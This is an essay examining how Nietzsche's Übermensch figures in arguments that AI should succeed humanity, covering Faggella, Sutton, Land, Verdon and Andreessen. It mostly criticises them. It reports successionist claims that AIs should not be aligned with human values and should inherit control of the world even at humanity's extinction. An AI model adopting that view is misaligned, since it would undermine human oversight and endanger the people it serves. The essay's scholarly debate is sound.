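# Nietzsche's Übermensch in arguments that AI should succeed humanity

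## What is the Übermensch, and what do AI successionists want?

The Übermensch is the being that the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche presented as humanity's goal in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*. English translations include "superman", "overman" and "overhuman". The book, whose first part Nietzsche published in 1883, is a story rather than a treatise. Its hero, named after the ancient Persian prophet Zarathustra (Zoroaster), comes down from a mountain to make speeches, the first of which is about the Übermensch.

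AI successionism is the much younger idea that artificial intelligence is humanity's rightful heir and should take over, even if human beings die out. Some successionists quote Zarathustra's lines about man as a bridge. Some critics of the technology industry call its hurry to build such machines Nietzschean, and others call it a betrayal of Nietzsche. Knowing whether Nietzsche meant anything of the kind would not settle whether machine succession would be a good thing.

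### The speech in the market place

After ten years alone in the mountains, Zarathustra comes down to share his wisdom. On the way he meets an old hermit who still praises God, and he is surprised that the man hasn't heard that God is dead. He starts from God's death in what he teaches next. If no God gives human life a purpose, people will have to find one on earth, and Zarathustra proposes the Übermensch as that purpose.

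Zarathustra reaches a town where a crowd is waiting for a tightrope walker, and he tells them, in Adrian Del Caro's translation, "I teach you the overman." He says that man is something that shall be overcome, and asks what they have done to overcome him. Every creature so far has created something beyond itself, he says, and he asks whether they want to be the ebb of that flood and go back to the animals. To a human being, an ape is "a laughing stock or a painful embarrassment", and he says the human being will be the same to the Übermensch.

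Anyone reading this after Darwin sees a progression from worm to ape to human to whatever comes next, and this part of the speech is the easiest to apply to machines. But Zarathustra soon turns to religion. He begs his listeners to stay faithful to the earth and to distrust people who offer them hopes beyond it, who he says despise life and the body. He tells the crowd that the greatest thing they could experience is an hour of self-contempt, when their own happiness, reason and virtue seem like poverty and filth.

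Someone in the crowd shouts that they have heard enough about the tightrope walker and want to see him. Everyone laughs, and the tightrope walker, thinking this is his cue, begins his act.

Zarathustra describes mankind as a rope between animal and Übermensch, "a rope over an abyss". He says human beings are great because they are "a bridge and not a purpose", and lovable because they are "a crossing over and a going under". He then makes eighteen declarations that begin "I love". Among those he loves are people who sacrifice themselves so that the earth may one day belong to the Übermensch, and the inventor who labours "to build a house for the overman" and in that way wants his own going under.

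Del Caro points out that *untergehen*, the German verb translated as "going under," is the ordinary word for the setting of the sun, and that Nietzsche contrasts it with *übergehen*, to go over. Nietzsche also uses *untergehen* for Zarathustra's walk down the mountain to rejoin humankind, so the phrase need not mean death. But several of the people Zarathustra loves do want to perish, so there is a basis for finding self-sacrifice in the passage.

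The crowd keeps laughing, so Zarathustra appeals to its pride by describing the most contemptible creature he can think of, the last man. The last man has left the regions where life was hard, because he needs warmth. He takes a little poison now and then for pleasant dreams. He works for entertainment but avoids strain. Nobody is rich or poor, nobody wants to rule or obey, and anyone who feels differently enters the asylum voluntarily. "We invented happiness," the last men say, and they blink. Zarathustra says that the last man is as hard to get rid of as the flea beetle and lives longest. He dreads a future in which humanity survives comfortably and no longer wants anything higher.

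The crowd loves it. Make us into these last men, they shout, and you can keep your Übermensch.

Soon afterwards a jester runs out along the rope, jeers that the tightrope walker is blocking the way for someone better, and jumps over him. The man falls and dies at Zarathustra's side. Dirk R. Johnson, in *Zarathustra's Overman, or the Suggestive Power of Metaphor*, reads the death as a turning point, after which Zarathustra sees better material for the Übermensch in a man like this, who did a dangerous job with courage. By the end of the Prologue, Zarathustra has given up on crowds and wants to speak to solitary individuals.

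### How little Nietzsche says about it

Zarathustra spends half a page on the last man's habits but describes the Übermensch in only a few images: the meaning of the earth, a sea that can take in a polluted stream, lightning and madness. He doesn't tell the crowd what body or abilities an Übermensch would have, or how many there would be.

Later passages, which Graham Parkes (2005) collects in the introduction to his translation of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, add only a little to the description. In *Ecce Homo*, one of his last books, Nietzsche explained the word as meaning "a type that has turned out in the best possible way", in contrast to modern people, "good" people, Christians and other nihilists. That is mostly a list of what the Übermensch is unlike. Zarathustra never claims to be one. He announces a possibility that will take generations, and he makes it the main purpose of marriage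 and having children. Parkes calls it a psychological goal rather than a political one. Because the description is so thin, readers have had to fill in the rest, and scholars still dispute how far the text limits their interpretations.

Translators partly interpret the Übermensch through the English word they choose. Alexander Tille, who made the first English version in 1896, wrote "Beyond-Man", which places the Übermensch beyond the human species. Thomas Common chose "Superman" in 1909, following George Bernard Shaw's play *Man and Superman*, which suggests a man with more of every quality. Walter Kaufmann attacked that choice in the 1950s, partly because of the comic-book hero, and preferred "overman". Del Caro keeps "overman" because it preserves the play on going over and going under. Parkes writes "Overhuman" because he wants readers to hear "human" in the word.

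Parkes also has the inventor prepare earth, animal and plant "for it", where Common and Del Caro have "for him". The German noun is masculine whatever it refers to, so the choice of pronoun can't be settled from the grammar. Readers can picture a machine more easily with "it" than with "him", although Parkes thinks people approach the Overhuman by regaining touch with their bodies and with nature.

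The translation of the verb *überwinden* matters at least as much as that of the noun *Übermensch*. The German sentence in *Also sprach Zarathustra* is "Der Mensch ist Etwas, das überwunden werden soll." Parkes has "shall be overcome" and Del Caro "must be overcome", while Common, in his version of *Zarathustra's Prologue*, has "is to be surpassed". A runner can surpass a rival who does nothing, but people overcome a fear, an illness or themselves through their own effort. "Overcome" therefore points an English reader more directly towards self-overcoming, one of Nietzsche's central ideas.

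Self-overcoming is Nietzsche's term for a living thing surpassing what it has been by mastering and reshaping its own drives and values. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900)* connects his ideal of "becoming what one is" with a constant struggle against one's psychological and intellectual inheritance.

Will to power is the striving that Nietzsche finds in all living things. Parkes warns against reading it as willpower or brute force. A tyrant's power ends when he dies, whereas Socrates and Jesus, who were executed, still change how millions of people understand the world. In *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche supposes that will to power extends beyond living things to the whole world, and commentators disagree about whether he meant this as a theory of the cosmos.

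Eternal recurrence is the thought that one's life will repeat endlessly, with every pain and pleasure in the same order. In *The Joyful Science* (also translated as *The Gay Science*), Nietzsche has a daemon bring this news to someone at their loneliest moment and asks whether they would curse the daemon or call him a god. He tried out arguments from physics for recurrence in his notebooks, but in the published passage he uses the idea to test whether a person can affirm the life they have lived.

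### Transhumanists, posthumanists and successionists

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed present human limits. Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), says transhumanists usually hope for radically longer lives, better minds and eventually mind uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer. They expect some version of humanity to continue, even if not in its current bodies.

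Two groups use the word "posthumanism" differently. Technological posthumanists want beings beyond the human to follow us, and those beings may be wholly artificial. Critical posthumanism is an academic current that questions the idea of "the human" itself. An essay in *Commonweal*, an American Catholic magazine, describes a posthumanist consensus that this idea no longer gives reliable guidance on what people ought to do. A scholar can hold that view without wanting humanity to die out. The same essay discusses Adam Kirsch's book *The Revolt Against Humanity*, which surveys posthumanist worldviews from transhumanism to "dark ecology", and some dark ecologists do welcome human extinction. A posthumanist's praise for Nietzsche is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of posthumanist it came from.

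Samuel, who reported from a New York symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity, defines AI successionists as people who think that AI is "our rightful heir — the next step in cosmic evolution". They believe AIs could become our moral superiors, so they think it is wrong to suppress them, or even to align them with human values, as most AI companies say they are trying to do. In their view, humanity should hand over the world to AI, even if humans then go extinct. As early as 2015, Samuel writes, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk did not want digital minds to take over.

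The definition combines a claim about worth (AIs could be better than people) with a claim about what to do (let them have the world), and someone can accept the first but reject the second. Successionism also differs from "AI handoverism", a label Connor Williams uses in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) for the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. Humans could live on for a very long time under such an arrangement, but they would not be in charge.

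Public statements often blur these differences. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then hands over to it. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Émile P. Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people, but Musk did not say in the post what would happen to the bootloader afterwards.

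In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026), a philosopher and fierce critic of Silicon Valley, argues that the word "successionism" draws attention to one faction and hides a larger one. Most members of the larger faction, as Torres describes it, want posthumans to supplant our biological species, but they want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. They hope an obedient superintelligence will help them merge with machines or upload their minds. Successionists would build new beings from scratch, which would displace people the way an invasive species displaces an island's native species. Torres counts both groups as "pro-extinctionist" and expects them to quarrel in public over which kind of extinction is better.

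The objection is right about the label, because a reporter who looks only for people who want AI to succeed humanity will miss those who hope to become machines themselves. Torres is less convincing about who belongs in the larger group. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with it, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital copies of human minds carry risks but might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. In these statements, neither man says that unmodified people should disappear, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say so in public.

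Torres distinguishes creating or becoming a posthuman species from replacing humanity with it, and grants that a person can want the first without the second. Torres calls this the "coexistence view" and thinks it hopeless, predicting that ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources they wanted. That may be right, but it depends on what the posthumans would care about, and people do sometimes protect creatures that are of no use to them. Even if the prediction is correct, a person who holds the coexistence view is mistaken about the outcome but does not want humanity to go extinct.

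Whatever labels are used, humanity transforming itself is different from humanity being replaced by something it built. If people lengthen their lives and alter their minds over many generations, their descendants may become as strange to us as we are to apes, but at every stage someone has changed and carried on. If a company trains an AI that replaces humanity, people disappear without having changed.

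Some cases are hard to classify as either of the two. Philosophers disagree about whether an uploaded copy of a person would be that person or only a likeness. A researcher at a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Most people want more from survival than that, and if learning from human writing is enough to make a machine our descendant, then almost any language model qualifies and the distinction is no longer useful.

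Zarathustra's speech in the Prologue has lines that suit each side. He demands that people change when he asks the crowd what they have done to overcome man. He also praises the inventor who builds a house for the Übermensch and wants his own going under. Anyone who quotes the Prologue to support a machine successor has to read the second line as covering an inventor who builds the successor as well as its house, and who overcomes nothing in himself.

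## Who uses Zarathustra to argue for a successor to humanity?

The best-known writers who quote Zarathustra on humanity's future are transhumanists, who hope to become the next stage themselves. Those who argue most openly today that machines should replace us rely on Zarathustra much less.

An entry on the website Critical Posthumanism notes that posthumanists of many kinds like to quote Nietzsche. It cites the scholar Stefan Herbrechter, who finds two versions of Nietzsche in this writing. One is a critic who challenges entrenched knowledge and accepts no final truth. The other, which arguments for a successor to humanity rely on, is a "prophetic vitalist" whose overhuman seems to foreshadow an enhanced posthuman.

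### Writers who quote the Prologue

The philosopher Max More was a leader of the Extropians, a transhumanist group of the 1990s. In his essay "On Becoming Posthuman" (1994), he calls humanity "a temporary stage along the evolutionary pathway". Zimmerman's *Last Man or Overman?* (2011) quotes the essay at length and reports that More cites part of Zarathustra's speech about the Übermensch. The speech suits More's claim that staying as we are would be a kind of failure. Zarathustra asks the crowd whether they want to be the ebb of the tide, and More writes that halting our advance would be "a betrayal of the dynamic inherent in life and consciousness".

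More's successor is ourselves. He wants "our own expansion", asks us to "take charge of ourselves", and urges us to "blast out of our old forms, our ignorance, our weakness, and our mortality". The people who set out in these sentences are the same people who arrive. A reader who wants to use More in favour of a machine that replaces humanity has to swap the subject halfway through. (In 2010 More defended the kinship between transhumanism and Nietzsche against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had played it down.)

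The inventor Ray Kurzweil sounds closer to successionism, but he intends to be one of the successors himself. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicts artificial intelligence far beyond our own within a few decades, and Zimmerman describes the expected result as passing "the evolutionary baton to post-organic beings". *Like Shattered Glass*, Butler's review of the book, reports that Kurzweil takes 250 pills a day to live until he can upload his mind into a computer. Kurzweil expects nonbiological intelligence to take over gradually inside augmented people, with no single day on which machines replace humans.

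Kurzweil also quotes the line about a rope over an abyss. According to Butler, he cites it as a worry about technology and then assures his readers that humanity is in no such position, because the path to the singularity leads up. Butler is hostile to Kurzweil. He follows the esoteric teacher Rudolf Steiner and believes that an evil spirit called Ahriman inspired Kurzweil's book. If his summary is accurate, though, Kurzweil keeps Zarathustra's idea that humanity leads to something higher, but quotes him in order to disagree about the danger. Zarathustra says that it is dangerous to cross the rope, to look back and to stand still, and soon afterwards a man falls from a tightrope and dies.

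Other writers use the idea of a ladder of beings without quoting Zarathustra. Zimmerman cites Mitchell Porter, a transhumanist who places us "midway in the chain of being from microbe to megamind". Porter expects the process to settle down only when it reaches something like "a galaxy full of Jupiter-brains", planet-sized computers working on projects that we mostly couldn't understand.

Some writers borrow only Nietzsche's word. *A.I., a new 'superhuman' and the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, a *Fortune* article by Shin and Lichtenberg (2023), opens with the Prologue and presents AI as the latest revival of Nietzsche's Superman. The Center for the Study of World Religions (2024) noted that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen titled part of his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" "Becoming Technological Supermen". In AI research, "superhuman" usually means better than people at some task. Chess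 programs have been superhuman in that sense since the 1990s, but nobody took them for the Superman whom Zarathustra calls the meaning of the earth.

An essay in Triple Ampersand (2022) takes the image of the bridge more seriously. It argues that a bridge must rest on both shores, so humanity has both a non-human past and a non-human future and is not an evolutionary dead end. The essay welcomes that future, but the image fits poorly with wanting humanity gone, since a bridge doesn't usually have to fall after people cross it.

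In an essay for Big Think, Shai Tubali comes closer than any other writer to naming AI as the Übermensch. He starts with Zarathustra's claim that there has never yet been an Übermensch, which excludes Napoleon and Cesare Borgia, whom Nietzsche elsewhere described in similar terms. Tubali then takes Zarathustra's comparison with apes literally. He reasons that if the Übermensch must be as far from us as we are from apes, an improved human would not qualify, and Nietzsche must have been dreaming of a new species. Zarathustra also says that people will have to create the Übermensch because it won't appear on its own. Tubali concludes that there is "good reason to include superintelligent machines among the potential candidates".

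Part of Tubali's case rests on a misreading. He quotes Zarathustra's question "Could you create a god?" and thinks the answer is yes. In the chapter it comes from, "On the Blessed Isles", Zarathustra expects the answer no and tells his listeners to stop talking about gods. He says they could create the Übermensch or, if they can't manage that themselves, remake themselves into its forefathers, a change in themselves that building a machine does not require.

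Tubali leaves his question open. He allows that the Overhuman may instead be an ideal of the human spirit, and he imagines that Nietzsche, if he were alive now, would stay devoted to the body and resist "bodiless cognition". He also reassures readers that "no one is suggesting humanity would vanish", although some people are suggesting it.

### Faggella and Sutton

Daniel Faggella, the founder of Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, is the main promoter of the idea of a "worthy successor". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* describes this as a successor to humans that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with at least human breadth) might produce. Faggella explained the idea on the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024), and then began to hold symposia about it.

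One of these events took place in a $30 million mansion on a cliff above the Golden Gate Bridge. WIRED's report, which the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted, includes Faggella's definition, in which the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be to produce a mind so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, decide where life goes next. He told the reporter that the event focused on a "posthuman transition" and not on "AGI that eternally serves as a tool for humanity". The New York symposium that Sigal Samuel attended for Vox followed in September 2025. Her article opens with the opposite view from Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, who wants AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing".

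Samuel's long account of the successionists never mentions Nietzsche. She traces their case to a story about cosmic evolution and a belief in "higher goods". According to WIRED, Faggella cited Nietzsche and Spinoza in San Francisco for the idea that most of the value in the universe is still undiscovered. That idea is closer to Nietzsche's hope for new values than to Zarathustra's image of man as a rope or a bridge, and Faggella's definition of a worthy successor doesn't depend on it.

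Richard Sutton is a computer scientist and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Torres quotes him in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable", that the machines may "displace us from existence", and that we should not resist. Torres pairs him with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in the 1980s that our genes had "finally outsmarted themselves" by producing minds that would take over from them. Moravec thought we should be glad for these "children of our minds". Neither man mentions Nietzsche in the lines Torres quotes, and Moravec bases his sequence of stages on genes and an arms race rather than on Zarathustra.

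The writers who quote the Prologue mostly want to be transformed themselves, while those who want humanity replaced mostly argue from evolution. Both groups see humanity as a stage on the way to something else. Elon Musk's phrase "biological bootloader" expresses the same idea in computing terms.

### The argument for making way

None of these writers sets out the whole argument in steps, and More and Kurzweil would probably refuse the last step if it meant dying out. Put together from what they do say, it goes roughly like this:

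1. Humanity is a transitional stage.
2. The worth of a transitional stage lies in what it leads to.
3. Humanity should lead to a being that surpasses it in the respects that matter.
4. AI will be such a being.
5. So humanity should make way for AI.

Zarathustra states the first premise and a weaker version of the second. He says that human beings are great because they are a bridge, but not that they have no other worth. For the third premise he offers the image of a human looking at an ape, but he doesn't explain which respects matter, and he offers nothing for the fourth. His praise for people who want their own going under gives some support to the conclusion, if "going under" means perishing. He is a character in a story, making a speech to townspeople who laugh at him, and he doesn't argue for any of these claims.

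The premises therefore have to be defended without Nietzsche. Samuel's article contains three objections that don't depend on any view about him: the cosmos has no goal, nobody can derive what people ought to do from what evolution does, and value is always value to someone.

The first premise is true if it means only that species change or die out, which is as true of the flea beetle as of humans. But "stage" suggests a route with a destination, and natural selection has none. It favors whatever traits help organisms reproduce in the conditions of the time, and lineages have sometimes lost eyes or a brain as a result.

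In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), a blogger who once believed in replacement, credits the physicist Max Tegmark with the best version of the ladder. In Tegmark's scheme, genes fix almost everything about Life 1.0, such as trees and insects. Life 2.0, mostly human beings, can learn and pass on what it has learned. Life 3.0, the machine, can also redesign its own hardware. Shapiro calls the model "entirely unassailable" at the material level. It may be unassailable as a classification, but the version numbers make it look like a series of upgrades. Being easier to change doesn't make something better, since it can also change for the worse.

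A successionist can answer that over billions of years matter has produced cells, then animals, then minds, and that this may be a real trend even if no one intended it. But a trend, such as the gradual burning out of the stars, doesn't create a duty to continue it.

Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable doesn't show that people should bring it about. If they can't stop it, they don't need a duty to help it along, and if they can, it isn't inevitable and they need a reason to let it happen. At most, inevitability supports preparing well and not wasting effort on resistance, which would be sensible if the prediction were certain. Even then, when and how succession happens could matter a great deal, as it does with death, which is also inevitable.

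Shapiro doubts the prediction. He accepts that machines will surpass people at nearly everything, because people always want a better machine than the one they have. But he denies that replacement will follow, because people also want to survive, and he thinks no investor would pay for humanity's replacement. This argument is the weakest part of his essay, because investors already pay for systems that do more and more of what people do, and nobody has to market those systems as a replacement for humanity. Shapiro himself raises the possibility that people will hand over one decision at a time for generations, but he says only that he isn't convinced. His better suggestion is that people with superintelligent help might choose to become healthier and more beautiful humans instead of leaving the human form behind.

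The second premise doesn't hold for stages of a life, though it looks plausible for bridges and scaffolding, which people build for the sake of something else. Childhood leads to adulthood, but a child who dies at nine has not had a worthless life, and parents who enjoy their six-year-old daughter's company aren't just looking forward to the woman she will become.

The premise also undermines the successor. More wants "an unlimited progression", in which every stage gives way to a further one. If each stage's worth lies in what comes next, then the worth of the AI that replaces us lies in whatever replaces it, and so on without end, so no stage is ever worth anything for its own sake. More might reasonably reply that the value is in the process. But humanity is already part of that process, so it has some of the value and does not need a successor to justify it.

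The third and fourth premises depend on which respects matter. Shapiro notes that we have been building machines that outdo us for generations. Telescopes see farther than our eyes, for example, and hydraulic presses push harder than hundreds of people. No one proposes that these machines should succeed us. Intelligence is a more serious candidate for a respect that matters, and AI systems already outperform most experts at many kinds of intellectual work. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects that talk of "superhuman" AI erases what is most important about being human. Showing that AI scores higher than people doesn't answer her objection, because she disputes what is being scored.

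The objection that something has value only if it has value to someone is harder on successionists than the others. If a machine civilisation filled the galaxy with engineering and mathematics but no machine in it experienced anything, nobody would be there to value what it had made. Faggella has seen this problem and, according to WIRED, said in San Francisco that a worthy successor must be conscious and able to keep evolving and generating new experiences. The objection doesn't rule out a conscious successor, because its future could go well or badly for it. But the case for succession then depends on whether an AI is conscious, which no one knows how to settle. There is no agreed test for whether an AI feels anything, and a system trained on human writing will describe feelings fluently whether or not it has them.

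Faggella's definition is also difficult to apply because it relies on human judges. He asks for a being that "you" would gladly prefer to humanity. To his credit, this is a higher standard than power or inevitability. But Zimmerman describes the singularity as the arrival of an intelligence whose aims ordinary people couldn't glimpse, and Porter expects projects that we couldn't understand. The further a successor surpasses us, the less able we are to check that it is wise as well as powerful. We would have to approve of it on trust before handing over control, because afterwards our opinion would make no difference.

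Even a being better than us in every way that matters wouldn't be entitled to our place. Shapiro calls the step from "superior" to "must take over the cosmos" a "non sequitur from hell". A kinder and cleverer family doesn't have the right to move into your house. He also asks who decides that humanity is inferior, unworthy and irredeemable, and says successionists need all three to be true. But they don't, because a successionist could think highly of humanity and still think something else would be better, just as a parent can be proud of their own life and hope their children's lives will be better. Shapiro's charge of misanthropy may fit some successionists, but the argument for succession doesn't require misanthropy.

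Successionists usually reply that people who want humanity to keep its place are prejudiced in favour of their own species. They might add that humans ten thousand years from now will be strangers to us, and may share no more of our values than an AI would. Perhaps we have no strong reason to prefer those distant humans to an AI. But more than eight billion people are alive now, with plans and children, and they don't have to prove that they are the best possible occupants of the planet before they may object to being removed. Unlike the apes whose relatives became human, the people whom Faggella and Sutton want to step aside have opinions about being replaced.

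This reply is weaker against a peaceful succession, in which no one dies early and people gradually choose to have fewer children and leave more to machines. No living person would have the same kind of complaint. The remaining questions would be whether the end of humanity is a loss in itself and whether a flourishing world of conscious machines could make up for it. Reasonable people disagree, and neither side can prove its case by pointing to evolution.

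In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit explains why the idea attracts people. Progress in AI and its dangers are painful to think about, he argues, and an ideology can relieve the pain by presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Zarathustra's lines suit the heroic version because they present people who are about to lose everything as giving it away. Kulveit's account is about why a belief spreads, and a comforting belief can still be true. The belief that humanity deserves to last forever is comforting too, so a similar account could also explain its appeal.

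## Is AI accelerationism Nietzschean?

Accelerationists want technological and market change to go faster, and they draw on Nietzsche to different degrees. The British philosopher Nick Land borrows a phrase that goes back to Nietzsche's notebooks, and he expects machine intelligence to leave humanity behind. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc), doesn't mind whether intelligence stays biological, but he argues from thermodynamics. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen quotes Zarathustra at length but wants people to stay in charge. Critics often treat the three as one group, which is understandable because *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) lists Land, Verdon's online persona and Nietzsche among its "patron saints".

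### Nick Land's runaway process

In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked what revolutionaries should do about capitalism. They could withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised poor countries to do. Or they could go further in the direction the market was already taking and "accelerate the process", a phrase that Deleuze and Guattari credited to Nietzsche.

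In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land finds the whole of accelerationism in this passage. He explains the process as positive feedback, an idea from engineering in which each change causes more change in the same direction. A thermostat uses negative feedback instead, turning the heating off when a room gets too warm so that the temperature stays roughly the same. Land thinks commerce and industry have driven each other's growth through positive feedback throughout modern history. In his view, the process has no purpose except its own growth, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

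Land told the same story more wildly in "Meltdown", an essay that Epoch Magazine dates to 1994. In it, markets learn to manufacture intelligence, social order crumbles, and "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". The essay, which is in Land's collection *Fanged Noumena*, also reworks Zarathustra's most famous line. Land writes of capital: "Man is something for it to overcome: a problem, drag."

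Zarathustra taught that man is something to be overcome, and he wanted people to do the overcoming. By adding "for it", Land makes capital do the overcoming and treats people as an obstacle that slows it down. He doesn't claim that people will enjoy the result. According to City Journal, when someone asked Land whether human experience mattered, he said he didn't see why it should have any special priority.

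### What Nietzsche wanted to hasten

The phrase that Deleuze and Guattari quoted comes from an 1887 notebook entry about "the strong of the future". Nietzsche never published the entry, but his editors printed it after his death as section 898 of *The Will to Power*.

Nietzsche says that necessity and accident have occasionally produced the conditions for a stronger kind of human being, and that we now understand enough to create those conditions on purpose. He says education has so far made people into instruments for the society of their day. If there were strength to spare, some of it could serve future needs instead.

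The process Nietzsche describes is the levelling of European man. Europeans were becoming more alike and, in his eyes, smaller. He writes that this process "should even be accelerated", because he thinks the shrinking of the average person drives people to think about cultivating the opposite, a race with a surplus of will, responsibility, self-reliance and the ability to set its own goals. He wants the gulfs between ranks of people to widen at the same time.

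Nietzsche says that once Europeans have become alike, they will need a justification, which they will have if they serve a "higher and sovereign race" that stands on their shoulders. This race should not only rule but also have energy left for beauty, bravery, manners and abstract thought. He compares it to a hothouse for rare plants.

Crooked Timber's *The Stuff Nietzsche Said* (2015) quotes a companion entry from the late notebooks and calls it pretty much the worst thing in them. Nietzsche describes mankind as a "machinery" of interests that fit together ever more tightly. He thinks this must provoke a counter-movement, in which mankind secretes a "luxurious surplus", a stronger type that lives under different conditions from the average person. He calls this type the Übermensch.

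A defender of Land can draw on these two entries, which describe an economy that turns people into parts of a machine but justifies this by producing something higher. If that something higher is artificial intelligence, then humanity was the host in which it developed. Land also shares Nietzsche's hostility to equality. The New World reports that he and the blogger Curtis Yarvin expressed contempt for egalitarianism.

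But Land leaves out most of the fragment. Nietzsche wanted to hasten a change in people for the sake of a type of human being whose qualities he listed. Land wants the process for its own sake, so he neither has nor seeks the justification Nietzsche demanded. Nietzsche's higher type also needs everyone else to keep working beneath it. In another entry, he wants to preserve the weak because there is so much "finicking work" to do. He imagined a permanent hierarchy in which the lower ranks are never replaced.

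That hardly counts in Nietzsche's favour. An accelerationist who proved that Nietzsche agreed with him here would be drawing support from a plan to use most people for the benefit of a few.

Critical Legal Thinking's *Deleuze and the Accelerationsists* (2014) asks which process we are supposed to accelerate. It relies on Deleuze's earlier book about Nietzsche, which distinguishes creativity that carries people and societies beyond what they were from creativity that only produces values that preserve a decadent culture. Deleuze calls the second kind a will to nothingness. We can tell them apart by what they produce. The essay argues that Land treats capitalism's inventiveness as creativity in general, although firms adopt an invention only when it promises a profit. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who want to use the same technology for anti-capitalist ends, similarly accuse him of confusing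 speed with acceleration.

Land replies that nobody can separate capitalism from technological acceleration, because anything that keeps acceleration going is capital "by essence". This makes his claim true by definition. If "capital" means whatever sustains acceleration, then a socialist laboratory that invented a better computer would count as capital, and we would still have to ask whether acceleration was a good idea.

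### Verdon's argument from physics

Verdon posted as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* revealed his name (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He and another pseudonymous writer, bayeslord, set out their theory in the summer of 2022. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter organises itself. Matter that captures energy from its surroundings can maintain and copy itself. They infer that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into more entropy.

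They treat evolution, intelligence and capitalism as special cases of this principle. Evolution selects whatever copies itself best. Intelligence does the same job faster by spotting patterns that lead to resources. Capitalism is a larger intelligence made up of competing firms and states. E/acc aims to follow "the will of the universe" by letting these processes run faster, with markets in control instead of regulators.

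Verdon and bayeslord think intelligence will have to leave biology behind to spread to the stars, and e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They contrast this with transhumanism, and predict that insisting on the human form will one day look like believing that the sun goes round the earth. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist. He and bayeslord don't say that human beings should die out, but nothing in their principle counts against it.

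The notes mention Land, who also saw capitalism as a form of intelligence, but not Nietzsche. The closest they come to him is the phrase "the will of the universe", which sounds like the will to power extended to the whole world. Nietzsche would probably have mocked this idea, as he mocked the Stoics in *Beyond Good and Evil* for wanting to live according to nature. He says that nature is wasteful and indifferent, and that the Stoics read their own ideals into it and then claimed to be obeying it.

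Verdon and bayeslord do something similar when they move from entropy to value. A forest fire turns free energy into entropy much faster than the forest did, but nobody considers the fire an improvement. When they state their goal, they replace entropy with "utility", which civilisation is supposed to produce from free energy. Utility has to be useful to someone, and no one can work out from thermodynamics who that should be. A reader commenting on the notes imagined a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines, on the grounds that the universe wants the nutrients in her body back.

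Verdon's version of e/acc comes close to successionism, and it isn't Nietzschean in any useful sense. A refutation should address its claims about physics and value, and doesn't need to discuss Nietzsche.

### Andreessen's supermen

Of the texts discussed here, Andreessen's manifesto draws on Nietzsche the most but deals the least with AI succeeding humanity. Andreessen reprints much of Nietzsche's speech about the last man, the comfortable creature who no longer wants anything higher, and declares him the enemy. He also counts bureaucracy, degrowth, the precautionary principle and the ivory tower among the enemies.

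Andreessen's section "Becoming Technological Supermen" is less radical than its title suggests. He wants people to get a technical education, learn practical skills and work in teams. He says that "all the machines work for us" and that we will always be the masters of technology. He also wants the human population to reach 50 billion or more, and he lists depopulation among his enemies. He does not propose in these passages that AI should succeed humanity.

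Low (2026) reports in *Superhuman Fantasies*, an essay for The Point, that Andreessen called Elon Musk the closest thing we have to a Nietzschean Übermensch on a podcast in 2022. Andreessen admired Musk's dictatorial way of running companies and compared it to what Nietzsche called "master morality", the values of people who take their own strength as the measure of what is good. Donald Trump and Kanye West also came up as candidates.

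Nietzsche admired people who commanded others, Napoleon above all, so Andreessen has some basis for calling him a patron saint. But Andreessen defends his heroes in a way that Nietzsche rejected. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is a kind of philanthropy. Nietzsche wrote in his notebooks that a person's value doesn't lie in being useful to others. In the fragment on levelling, he justifies the many by their service to the few, which is the reverse of Andreessen's more democratic argument.

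Andreessen also reverses Land's view. He borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine", which according to City Journal conveys "mankind's total powerlessness", but says that the machine serves us. That hope will come true only if people can keep control of very capable machines. Yet he lists "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the names of a campaign to demoralise society. If he is wrong about control, his policies could lead to the future that Land describes, even though he doesn't want it.

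Journalists have sometimes described the machine itself as the superman. In an article on the manifesto, Fortune (2023) wrote that for Nietzsche, technology would let humans determine their own fate, and the machine would take God's place. In the Prologue, the Übermensch takes God's place, and no machines appear. A few months earlier, Shin and Lichtenberg reported that Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, had hailed AI as the "Birth of Superhuman". But Son also told shareholders that he had used AI to come up with more than 600 inventions in less than a year, which attributes the new powers to him rather than to the machine.

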